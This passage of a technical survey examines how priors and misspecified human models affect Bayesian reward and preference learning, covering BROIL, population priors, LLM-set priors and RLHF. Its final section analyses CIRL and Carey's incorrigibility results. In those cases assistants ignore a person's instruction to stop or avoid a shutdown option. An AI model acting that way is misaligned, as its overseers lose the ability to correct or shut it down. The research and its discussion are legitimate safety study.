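G₁ is the average gap between the log-likelihoods under the prior, and G₂ is the root-mean-square gap. For any fixed point x₀, m is the average distance from x₀ under the first posterior, and s is the root-mean-square distance from x₀ under the prior. The result requires a prior with finite variance and a finite G₂, but not bounded rewards or a likelihood with a limited slope, so it covers normal priors on feature weights, which Sprungk's W1 theorem for changes of prior excludes. A new prior can put probability on very distant reward functions, but a new likelihood can only reweight those the prior already allows.

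Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask a similar question about learners that watch a person act and then pick the reward parameters that best fit the behavior, without using a prior. They measure error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed behavior from the real behavior, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

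In their worst case, a small error in the assumed model makes the inferred reward badly wrong. If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model, dataset and tolerance, they can construct a person whose behavior differs from the model by less than the tolerance but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. The error is this large even though the observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take.

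In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. The person behaves as the model assumes unless her reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case a narrow interval around the observed action becomes a billion times as likely. If the interval is a trillionth wide, its total probability is still only about 0.1%. Under the true rule, the observed action is overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but the learner's model omits this exception. As with the slider in the brittleness results, the effect depends on very fine-grained data. A comparison has only two possible answers, and an answer with a probability of 50% can't become more than twice as likely.

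Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic and prove a more hopeful result under two assumptions. The log-probability of each action must curve downwards as a function of the reward parameters, at a rate of at least c everywhere. The true reward must also be the unique best fit to the data under the true model of behavior. Then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average model error

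The average is over the states that the person visits, and the model error counts only at her true reward.

For one repeated comparison, c is the smallest value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) over the allowed reward differences u. Suppose A's reward is higher by 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time, but the person chooses it 70% of the time. With unlimited answers, the learner infers a difference of 0.85, a squared error of 0.023. If the designer limits differences to between −1 and 1, the bound on the squared error is 0.024, close to the actual error. If the limits are −4 and 4, the bound is 0.27. Without limits, c is zero and there is no bound.

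The theorem is less helpful with few answers because it assumes that the true reward fits the answers best, which rules out sampling error. For example, if all five answers favor A, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite, even if the model of how people answer is perfect.

Hong and colleagues tested whether realistic biases cause errors as large as those in the worst case. In three small grid worlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from a simulated person who either underestimated the risk of slipping or undervalued later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning. In all of these experiments, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

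They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program trained to imitate their pooled play stood in for the true human. As the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the program's play, the error in the inferred reward fell. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one number to infer, and none used comparisons.

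Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach the opposite conclusion, that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when the curvature condition holds. They also reject squared distance as a measure of reward error. Multiplying every reward by 100 gives a reward function that is far from the original but ranks all policies the same way. Two reward functions close to zero can also be very near each other and still rank policies in opposite orders. They instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

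Their measure suits a designer who only needs the best policy. By that standard, assuming the wrong β does no harm once there are many answers, because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. They therefore disagree with Hong and colleagues partly about which errors matter and partly about whether to plan for typical biases or for every possible one.

Some errors in the likelihood do change the ranking, even with unlimited comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs preferences among four responses, a, b, c and d, that no set of rewards can reproduce under the Bradley–Terry model. A statistic based on the log-odds of the true preferences favors the group {a, b} over {c, d}, but the best-fitting rewards give {a, b} the lower average. Neither more answers nor a better prior over rewards would fix this, because no rewards in the model match the preferences.

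### Preferences close to certainty

The Bradley–Terry model also predicts answers about pairs the person has never compared. If she has compared A with C and C with B, her odds of choosing A over B are the product of the odds for those two pairs. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) shows that such predictions can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the probabilities for the compared pairs when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

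In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, people in a dataset choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time. Two trained models both learn the 2% correctly, but one estimates the chance of A over C at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. The first then predicts that people choose A over B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50.1%. (The paper gives 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every model with a smooth, increasing link between reward differences and probabilities has regions where the sensitivity of one predicted probability to another is arbitrarily large.

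These regions are small. According to their formula for the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted probability changes more than twice as fast as the probability of A over C in about 7% of all combinations of the two known probabilities, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. But a learner with a wide prior reaches extreme probabilities after only a few unanimous answers, such as the earlier estimate of 98% after five answers for A.

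Extreme probabilities are also hard to distinguish using comparisons. A 98.01% chance of choosing A over C corresponds to a reward difference of 3.9, and a 99.99% chance to a difference of 9.2. Yet someone with the smaller difference would choose A in all of 50 comparisons 37% of the time. After 50 unanimous answers, the learner's estimate of the difference and its prediction for A against B therefore still depend heavily on the standard deviation of its prior or, equivalently, on β.

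## Priors used in preference learning and their measured effect

Even after 50 unanimous answers, a learner's estimate of how strong the preference is depends on the standard deviation of its prior, which designers have to supply. They may use a convenient default, other people's answers, the person's own words, or a model trained earlier for another purpose. Most experiments on these choices compare a learner with an informative prior to one with a default prior and report which predicts or behaves better.

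Predictive accuracy doesn't measure prior sensitivity. Suppose the person chooses A in five of her first six answers. The optimist's estimate of p is then 0.82 and the pessimist's is 0.55. Both predict that she will choose A next, so they are equally accurate, even though their posteriors are 0.27 apart in W1. Accuracy can also differ widely when the posteriors are close. Two learners with estimates of 0.495 and 0.505 may be only 0.01 apart, yet if she actually chooses A 70% of the time, the first predicts her choices correctly 30% of the time and the second 70%. A gain in accuracy therefore shows that one prior suited the people in the experiment better than another, but not how far apart the posteriors were.

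### Default priors

The usual default is a normal prior centred on zero, which designers often adopt without calling it a prior. They fit the reward weights w by minimizing

−ln L(D | w) + (λ/2) |w|²

where |w| is the length of the weight vector. The second term, a ridge penalty, discourages large weights. The w that minimizes this sum is also the peak of the posterior under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ for each weight. Setting λ to 0.01 therefore amounts to choosing a prior standard deviation of 10.

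Whether a prior standard deviation of 10 on a feature's weight is large depends on how the designer scales the features. For two films that differ on only one feature, the prior standard deviation of their reward difference is 1 if they differ by 0.1 and 10 if they differ by 1.

A default Beta prior on choice probabilities can imply very different beliefs about how strong preferences are than a normal prior on the reward difference. Under the flat prior, Beta(1,1), there is a 10% chance that the person picks the same option more than 95% of the time. Under the normal prior, that chance is 0.3% if the standard deviation is 1 and 77% if it is 10.

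Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, apply Beta priors to trajectories of simulated robots. Comparisons can't reveal the average reward, so they set it to zero. Then φ = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)) is the probability that a trajectory with reward r beats an average one, and they give φ a Beta(a, b) prior. Rewriting this as a prior on r multiplies the density by φ(1 − φ), which makes it proportional to

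φ^a (1 − φ)^b

This is the likelihood of *a* wins and *b* losses against the average trajectory. The optimist's Beta(4,1) would count as four wins and one loss.

UA-PbRL uses a neural network to set a and b separately for each trajectory, giving a sharper prior to trajectories that people have compared often. But the network learns a and b from the same comparisons that the learner then uses to update the prior. Berger and Berliner's method of picking the prior with the highest evidence also uses the answers twice. A simplified example with one unknown shows the effect. Four answers for A and one for B turn a flat prior into Beta(5,2), with a standard deviation of 0.16. Using that as the prior and updating on the same five answers gives Beta(9,3), with a standard deviation of 0.12, as if there had been ten answers.

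Xu and colleagues tested the learned prior by replacing it with Beta(1,1) and changing nothing else. In two simulated tasks, a robot had to reach a goal, and random noise disturbed its movements in a risky region along the way. Compared with Beta(1,1), the learned prior reduced the average time in the risky region from 44 steps to 22 for a walking robot and from 252 to 114 for a swimming one. The average reward rose from −2,061 to −1,896 for the walker but fell from −2,711 to −2,913 for the swimmer, a drop about as large as the reported standard deviations. Both versions learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so the change in behavior can be attributed to the prior. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true rewards, not from people.

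### Other people's answers

A designer with answers from many people can use a hierarchical model to set the prior for the next person. The model treats each person's reward weights as drawn from a population distribution, and her answers as dependent on her own weights. The designer estimates the population distribution from everyone's answers and uses it as the newcomer's prior. In 2018, Richard Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model to infer individuals' moral values from responses to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident.

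Suppose the population prior for the probability of choosing A over B is a Beta distribution whose parameters add up to s. After a newcomer has answered n times, the estimate of her probability of choosing A is a weighted average of the population mean and the share of her answers that were A. The population mean has weight s / (s + n), so if s is 5, it counts for half of the estimate after five answers and a fifth after twenty.

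Suppose 90% of people choose A 80% of the time, and the other 10% choose it 20% of the time. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as this population is roughly Beta(3.7, 1.3), close to the optimist's prior. The table uses Beta(4, 1) as the population prior and gives the root-mean-square error of the estimate of p, calculated from the update rule.

| | Flat prior, 5 answers | Population prior, 5 answers | Flat prior, 20 answers | Population prior, 20 answers |
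| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person in the majority | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Person in the minority | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Whole population | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The population prior lowers the overall error but doubles the minority's error after five answers. If only the average error were reported, this would look like an improvement.

Some of the harm comes from the shape of the prior. A Beta distribution with a single peak can't represent two separate groups. A learner whose prior includes both groups starts with a 10% chance that the newcomer belongs to the minority. If she then chooses B in four of five answers, that chance rises to 88%, and the learner estimates p at 0.27, compared with 0.5 for the learner with the Beta prior. However, the two-group learner assumes that everyone belongs to one of the two groups. If someone chooses A only 5% of the time,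 its estimate will never fall below 0.2, however many answers she gives.

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, train a neural network to learn both how preferences vary across a population and how to update on one user's answers. During training, the program repeatedly picks a user, gives the network some of her answers and scores its predictions of the others. The network turns each answer into a list of numbers, averages the lists and uses the result to adjust its reward function. The prior is implicit in what the network predicts for a user before it receives any of her answers, which depends on the users in the training data.

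One of their tests uses two equal groups of simulated users, who choose between numbers from 0 to 1. Both groups prefer higher numbers up to 0.5. Above that, one group still prefers higher numbers and the other prefers lower ones. If the pairs are random, the groups disagree about half of them, so a model with no information about the user can be right at most 75% of the time. The simulated users never make mistakes, so a single answer about a disputed pair reveals the user's group. The last column gives the accuracy this implies for a learner that is given both reward functions and applies Bayes' rule exactly.

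| Answers from the new user | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of exact updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The network learns quickly, but it needs about five answers to outperform exact updating with two. So when it has few answers, some of its error comes from imperfect updating rather than from a poor prior.

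*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a population using a small number K of prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from everyone's comparisons. Each person's preferences are a weighted average of the prototypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. For a newcomer, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and fits only her K weights. Before she answers anything, it can use the average weights of existing users.

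One test of the prototype method used summaries of Reddit posts, with a dataset in which most users always prefer the longer summary and a minority prefers the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten answers from each new user, the system correctly predicted 91.6% of new users' choices, compared with 92.8% for users in the training data. The best earlier method, which treats all new users alike, predicted 55.3% correctly. A few answers can therefore be enough to predict a new user's choices well when the population consists of a few types. But the preferences followed an artificial rule, and the number of prototypes matched the number of groups, so the test gives little evidence about people who fit neither type.

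Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system won't generalize to people outside the convex hull of the prototypes, meaning people whose preferences no weighted average of the prototypes can describe. For example, if every prototype represents some degree of preference for long summaries, no weighted average can describe someone who dislikes them. The restriction acts as a prior with zero probability outside the hull, so more answers from that person won't help unless the designer also updates the prototypes.

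Adding prototypes covers more people but makes each newcomer's preferences harder to learn. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the excess prediction error for new users in a simplified, linear version of the system. One term of the bound grows like √(K/m), where K is the number of prototypes and m is the number of answers from the newcomer, so four times as many prototypes require four times as many answers to keep that term the same. The bound describes an average over new users, so predictions for a rare type of user can still be poor when the bound is small.

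Real data on unusual people is also hard to find. Chen and colleagues point out that existing datasets often come from annotators who followed strict rubrics, which makes their answers more uniform. On one large collection of image comparisons, even a single prototype beat earlier methods.

*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses information from other cases in the likelihood rather than the prior, because an informative prior can introduce bias or make the learner less responsive to new data. The method learns from demonstrations, such as records of how a doctor treats patients, rather than from comparisons. It assumes that the designer already knows the reward functions behind some other sets of demonstrations. It estimates the likelihood of an action under a candidate reward function from what people with similar reward functions did in similar situations, giving the closest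 matches the most weight. Mandyam, Li and colleagues report that the posterior concentrates faster than in standard methods, even those with informative priors.

This moves other people's influence from the prior to the likelihood. If their behavior predicts hers poorly and the designer collects no more data from people like her, the resulting error may persist as she provides more data, as the error from the app's wrongly recorded answers did.

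### Earlier lessons and the person's own words

A prior can also come from the person's own demonstrations. In the experiments by Merker and colleagues, a robot arm starts with ten demonstrations of how to carry an object. The standard approach uses the posterior from these demonstrations, without adjustment, as the prior for the comparisons that follow. But if the demonstrator pays no attention to a feature, such as distance from a human, the robot's estimate of how much she cares about it can be misleading.

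Merker and colleagues summarize that posterior as a normal distribution and edit it in three blocks:

- For features that the person taught well, the prior keeps the mean and covariance from the demonstrations.
- For features she neglected, it treats all values alike, within a limit on the length of the whole weight vector.
- For features irrelevant to the task, it has a mean of zero and a small variance. A language model, given a description of the task, estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, which determines how small.

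In simulations covering 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior produced 13.0% more reward than the standard one after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one scene. A version that edited only the irrelevant features did better than the standard prior but worse than the full method, which suggests much of the gain came from discarding false confidence about the neglected features. The normal approximation without editing did worse than the standard prior.

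The edits can also do harm. Sometimes the robot wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected and reset the mean of its weight to zero, discarding a good estimate. It then did worse than a robot with the correct list of neglected features until the comparisons had replaced the lost information.

These percentages combine two effects, because the robot used its prior both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Robots with different priors therefore received different answers, whereas prior sensitivity is how much the inferred values change when the prior changes and the answers stay the same. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, each of whom answered ten comparisons per task, and the edited prior again led to significantly higher reward. But they gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test what happens when the robot identifies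 those features incorrectly.

In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues use what people say while physically correcting a robot to set the priors on its feature weights. Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone, which moves the car one unit further from the cone and one unit off the center of its lane. The correction alone doesn't show which change she wanted. If she also says "stay away from the cones", a language model marks the cone feature as relevant, and the system gives the cone weight a wide prior and the lane weight a narrow one. With no other information, each weight changes by its prior variance times the change in the feature. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, the cone weight moves by 1 and the lane weight by 0.01.

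A second language model proposes how far each weight should move and how confident it is. The system treats this proposal as a noisy measurement. If V is the prior variance, d the change in the feature, m the proposed shift and τ² the variance assigned to the proposal, then

change in weight = V (τ² d + m) / (V + τ²)

If the language model's proposal has no uncertainty, τ² is zero and the weight changes by m. If the proposal is extremely uncertain, τ² is very large and the weight changes by about V d, as it would without the proposal.

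One comparison isolates the effect of the prior by using the person's words only to set the variances. In a simulated drive past a cone and a puddle, this reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.30, and adding the proposed shifts reduced it to 0.08. In a task with a robot arm and two blocks, setting the variances this way made almost no difference (0.102 against 0.100), but the full method reduced the error to 0.044. So most of the benefit in the second task came from treating the person's words as evidence about the size and direction of the change, not from the prior.

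Real drivers were harder to learn from. In a study with 15 non-experts, the error was 0.58 with physical corrections alone and 0.46 with the full method. Some participants gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the system's features. None of these experiments used comparisons, but the same prior variances would work with a Bradley–Terry likelihood.

### Twenty choices and an adjustable prior

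Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) study comparisons directly in *From Weights to Words*. About 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and another 449 chose between films, with each person making 20 choices. A pretrained model represents every option as a list of 4,096 numbers, which is far too many to estimate a weight for each from 20 choices. A language model therefore lists reasons for choosing either option in a sample of pairs and condenses them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. The learner then estimates one weight per dimension.

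Using only ten dimensions is already a strong prior, since it rules out any preference they can't express. The first test compared the named dimensions with ten random directions in the same space of 4,096 numbers. For the third of participants who only made choices, the named dimensions improved predictions of those choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

The other participants also saw statements about what each choice implied, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". One group could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change it to any of five levels. The program averaged the responses into a vector w̄ and then minimized

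−ln L(D | w) + (λ/2) |w|² + (μ/2) |w − w̄|²

Together, the two penalties are equivalent to a normal prior on each weight with mean μw̄ / (λ + μ) and variance 1 / (λ + μ). In the dilemma study, μ was 2 and λ was 0.01, so the prior was centred almost exactly on w̄ with a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows how many percentage points the feedback added to accuracy, compared with using the same ten dimensions without it. For the tuned figures, Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the settings on one set of participants and measured accuracy on others.

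| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep or remove, tuned strength | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Five levels, tuned strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| Keep or remove, strength used in the study | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| Five levels, strength used in the study | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Three of the four gains at the strength used in the study were not statistically significant. The feedback helped most when the learner had seen only a few choices, and the curves with and without feedback converged as it saw more, as expected of a prior.

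People's approval was a poor guide to whether the prior worked. In the film study, participants who could keep or remove statements clearly preferred the summaries made with their feedback, but the feedback didn't improve predictions of their choices. Simulations also overestimated the benefit of feedback. In the dilemma study, feedback on five levels raised accuracy by 5.7 points for simulated people but by only 1.1 points for real people with the same settings.

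The feedback also depends on the choices. The program selects each statement based on the option the person has just picked, so if she keeps every statement, the prior mostly repeats her choices. The program then rescales w̄ to match the length of the weight vector it gets from the choices alone. As in UA-PbRL, the calculation uses some information twice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also varied the prior, using eight values of μ and five ways of converting the verbal levels into numbers. Accuracy was highest with μ at 5 or 0.3 for dilemmas, depending on the type of feedback, and at 0.01 or 0.1 for films. These values correspond to prior standard deviations from about 0.45 to 7. The exact figures are unreliable because the researchers chose the best values using the same participants on whom they measured accuracy. The results still show that a prior strength chosen for one topic may not suit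 another.

This comes close to a direct test of prior sensitivity, because the answers stay fixed while the prior changes. But the results are changes in accuracy, not distances between posteriors. A designer could calculate those distances from the published data by refitting each person's 20 choices under several values of μ, drawing samples from the posteriors and computing W1 for the reward difference between two options.

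### The pretrained model

A reward model for text or images usually starts from a network pretrained on a large amount of other data. Pretraining affects the prior over rewards even if the designer specifies only a standard normal distribution for the weights. If r(x) is a weighted sum of the features φ(x), and the weights are independent with variance 1, then the prior covariance between the rewards of x and y is φ(x)·φ(y), the sum of the products of their features. The pretrained model supplies the features, so it determines which rewards are correlated under the prior.

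Suppose two designers use different pretrained models with the same prior on the weights. One pair of replies differs in honesty and another differs in kindness. The prior correlation between the two reward differences is +0.5 with the first model and −0.5 with the second. If both reward differences have variance 1, these are the priors of the two learners who disagreed about kindness, so the designers' systems will disagree in the same way, although neither designer expressed an opinion about how honesty and kindness are related.

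The features also limit what a learner can infer. When Chen and colleagues kept the pretrained language model fixed and trained only a small network on top of it, they predicted new users' preferences for long or short summaries 74.7% of the time. When they retrained the language model as well, accuracy rose to 91.6%. The retrained system also had more adjustable parameters, so the fixed features may not explain the whole difference.

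A pretrained representation can sometimes provide a useful prior without names and descriptions from a language model. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared their ten named dimensions with the ten directions along which the options varied most, which a standard calculation finds without using language. The named dimensions predicted better for dilemmas but only about as well for films, where their advantage was that people could read and correct them.

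Pretraining has a second influence when a designer uses the learned reward to train a language model. In the usual method, which Kobalczyk and colleagues also describe, the designer maximizes

average reward − c × KL(new model‖base model)

where c sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. With no other constraints, the best solution gives each response y the probability

new(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y) / c) / Z

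where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(y) / c) as the likelihood. It is a prior over what the system writes, not over what the person values.

Further comparisons therefore don't reduce its influence in the same way. Suppose the learner knows exactly how much she prefers style A, a reward difference of 1.39, and c is 1. A base model that wrote in style A 80% of the time will now do so 94% of the time, while one that started at 20% will reach only 50%. Both designers have the correct reward function, so more answers from her won't change either figure. Reducing c to 0.5 raises the figures to 98% and 80%, but also makes the system more sensitive to errors in a reward function learned from few answers.

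## Choosing actions and questions when priors disagree

When the optimist's and the pessimist's posteriors lead to different actions, the designer has to pick one, find a compromise or ask the person another question. The choice depends partly on how much worse the wrong action could be than the right one, and W1 puts an upper limit on that difference.

### The cost of acting on the wrong posterior

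Let v(x, θ) be the value of option x when the unknown equals θ. Suppose changing θ by one unit changes no option's value by more than L. Two learners hold posteriors P and Q. Option a has the highest expected value under P, and option b has the highest under Q. If Q is the right posterior but the designer acts on P, the expected loss is E_Q[v(b)] − E_Q[v(a)].

1. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, an option's expected values under P and Q differ by at most L × W1.
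2. So E_Q[v(b)] is at most E_P[v(b)] + L × W1, and E_Q[v(a)] is at least E_P[v(a)] − L × W1.
3. Option a is the best under P, so E_P[v(b)] is no larger than E_P[v(a)].
4. Combining these gives

loss from acting on the wrong posterior ≤ 2 × L × W1

Suppose an email in style A is worth p to the person, and a safe option, such as a short neutral note, is worth 0.6 whatever she prefers. After four answers for A and one for B, the optimist values A at 0.8 and chooses it, while the pessimist values A at 0.5 and chooses the safe option. The pessimist's choice loses 0.2 if the optimist's posterior is right, and the optimist's choice loses 0.1 if the pessimist's posterior is right. L is 1 and W1 is 0.3, so the bound is 0.6.

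The bound is loose here because the value of only one of the two options depends on p. It is exact if the choice is between A, worth p, and B, worth 1 − p. The pessimist is then indifferent and might choose B. The optimist values B at 0.2 and A at 0.8, so by the optimist's estimate that choice loses 0.6.

With more answers, the learners can agree on which option to choose long before their estimates converge. If A keeps winning 80% of the time, the pessimist's estimate after n answers is (1 + 0.8n) / (n + 5), which passes 0.6 once n exceeds 10. Both learners then choose A, although their estimates still differ by almost 0.2. Actual answers won't match that proportion exactly. If p is 0.8, there is a 9% chance that the pessimist still prefers the safe option after 20 answers, and an 11% chance that it is indifferent.

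The bound compares the two posteriors with each other, not with the true value of p. If p is really 0.3, the optimist's choice loses 0.3, which is more than either posterior implies.

### Extreme options

A small W1 is reassuring only if L is small too. Suppose two narrow posteriors for a weight have means of +0.005 and −0.005 and are only 0.01 apart in W1. If an agent can change the matching feature by up to one unit in either direction, one learner recommends +1 and the other −1, and acting on the wrong posterior loses 0.01. The loss rises to 10 if the agent can change the feature by up to 1,000 units, and it can grow without bound if there is no limit on the change.

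This matters for systems that search for the best policy, because the search favors extreme options. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the sum of each feature's weight times the total amount of that feature the policy produces, so L is the length of the vector of totals. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a policy that collects one unit of a feature at every step has a total of 20. If the agent finds a way to collect 50 units per step, the total rises to 1,000.

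The loss is much smaller than the bound when an option can vary smoothly and has an ideal level. Suppose the assistant must choose a number x, and the person loses (x − p)². Each learner picks its posterior mean. The loss from using the wrong mean is the square of the difference between the two means, which is 0.09 after the five answers, compared with a bound of 1.2.

### Rules for more than one prior

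A designer who doesn't want to choose between the learners can choose a decision rule instead. One rule picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value over the set of priors. Another, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Applied to the two learners after five answers, the rules lead to different actions.

| | Optimist's value | Pessimist's value | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
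| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Safe option | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The worst-case rule picks the safe option, and minimax regret picks A. If the assistant can randomize, choosing A two-thirds of the time reduces the largest regret to 0.067. The results are the same if the set also contains all the Beta priors between the two learners' priors, because the extremes occur at those two priors.

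If the assistant ranks actions by their worst-case value, the most pessimistic prior in the set determines its choice. When the set contains every possible prior, the worst-case value of A stays at zero no matter how many answers the assistant gets, so it always chooses the safe option.

Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the decision even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose a third option, perhaps a more polished email in style B, is worth 1.5 × (1 − p). The pessimist values it at 0.75 and the optimist at 0.3. The largest regret for A rises to 0.25 because the pessimist now compares A with a better option. The safe option's largest regret stays at 0.2, so the decision switches from A to the safe option.

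The designer could also treat the learners as two hypotheses and give each a weight. If the weights start equal, the answers raise the optimist's weight to 90%, because they were 8.75 times as probable under its prior. The combined estimate of p is 0.77, which favors A. The assistant would choose A unless the designer had given the pessimist an initial weight above about 95%. The decision therefore depends much less on the initial weights than it would on the choice of a single learner. But weighting requires the designer to say how plausible each prior is, which someone who uses a set of priors may be unwilling to do.

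### Caution within one posterior

Some methods build caution into the choice of policy but use only one posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduce a method called BROIL that maximizes

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases)

The averages are over reward functions sampled from the posterior, or from the prior if there are no data. The worst cases are the reward functions under which the policy does worst, typically the worst 5% or 1%. In finance, the average over these worst cases is called conditional value at risk. With λ = 1 the agent ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases. When there are finitely many states and actions and the agent knows how its actions change the state, BROIL becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

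In one experiment, an agent had to decide when to replace parts in an aging machine. Not replacing them had a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, especially for old machines. The agent sampled 2,000 reward functions from its prior. When it considered only the expected cost (λ = 1), it never replaced the parts. When it considered only the worst 1% of outcomes (λ = 0), it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines at the two middle stages.

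A policy's performance can be measured by its total reward or by how much that reward exceeds a demonstrator's, and the two measures can lead to opposite behavior. In a grid of red and white cells, a demonstrator walked only on white, which left the penalty for red unclear. An agent maximizing its worst-case total reward took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also be heavily penalized and a shorter path crosses fewer of them. An agent maximizing its worst-case margin over the demonstrator avoided red, because crossing it would mean doing worse than the demonstrator if red were heavily penalized.

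The linear program doesn't work for robots with continuous movements. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to these robots with PG-BROIL, which improves a policy in small steps. At each step, the agent tries out its current policy and scores the resulting behavior under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy to raise the average score, with extra weight on the reward functions that gave the lowest scores. Scoring the same behavior under many reward functions takes computation but no extra experience. Javed and colleagues also apply PG-BROIL to posteriors inferred from comparisons of trajectories, and report that it outperforms other imitation methods when the demonstrations are ambiguous.

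For the email assistant, the optimist's average for p is 0.8, and its average over the worst 5% of its posterior is 0.50. Under BROIL, the assistant would choose the safe option if λ were below about one-third. Caution can protect the person from the optimist's prior only because that prior is weak and leaves a wide posterior. If a more confident designer uses the prior Beta(80,20), which also has a mean of 0.8, and the person chooses A in only one of five answers, the posterior mean is 0.77 and the average over the worst 5% is still about 0.68. The assistant would then choose A even with λ = 0, whereas a learner with a flat prior would estimate p at 0.29.

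A posterior's worst cases can only be ones that its prior allowed, so a confident but wrong prior leaves out the cases that matter. Brown, Niekum and Petrik acknowledge that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, and they refer readers without a good prior to robust Bayesian analysis. A designer could combine BROIL with that approach by computing each policy's BROIL score under every prior in a set, then picking the policy whose lowest score is highest.

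### When a wrong prior overrides a correction

A person who notices that an assistant is about to do something harmful can tell it to stop. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), her instruction is evidence about her values. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that this evidence can give the assistant a reason to obey, without special shutdown code.

A small calculation shows how much this depends on the prior. Suppose an action is worth +1 or −1 to the person, and the assistant gives probability h to −1. It can act at once or let her decide, and she makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting at once is worth 1 − 2h on average. Letting her decide is worth 1 − h − e, so it is better by

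h − e

The assistant has a reason to defer only if it considers harm more likely than a mistake on her part. It also obeys her instruction to stop only under this condition. Suppose she makes mistakes 1% of the time. If the assistant's prior probability of harm, h, is 5%, her instruction raises the probability to 84%, and the assistant stops. If h is 0.5%, her instruction raises the probability to only 33%, and the assistant carries on.

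The two priors are 0.045 apart in total variation, but the posteriors are 0.51 apart. As in the stability theorems, the gap grows because both assistants considered the instruction improbable before hearing it, at 5.9% and 1.5%. If she said "stop" again and her mistakes were independent, the second assistant's probability of harm would rise to 98%.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes a related failure in which the reward function contains a programming error. A system can follow a safe plan worth 1 or a risky plan equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value is correct and advises the system. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system value the risky plan at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so a system with this error prefers the risky plan whatever she says.

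In 5% of cases, the risky plan is harmful and the system is faulty, and these cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. Since no case is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever advice she gives. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey, because shutdown is worth 0 and the faulty system estimates that continuing is worth at least 2. If shutdown is hard-coded instead, she can advise the safe plan and shut down any system that ignores this advice, which raises the average result to 0.9.

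Hard-coding works only while the system can't avoid the situation in which she can shut it down. Carey tries two repairs:

- A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut down, so it achieves nothing.
- A reward equal to what the system would have earned by continuing makes it nearly indifferent. But if avoiding the shutdown option brings any small benefit, such as parts it can reuse, the system avoids it.

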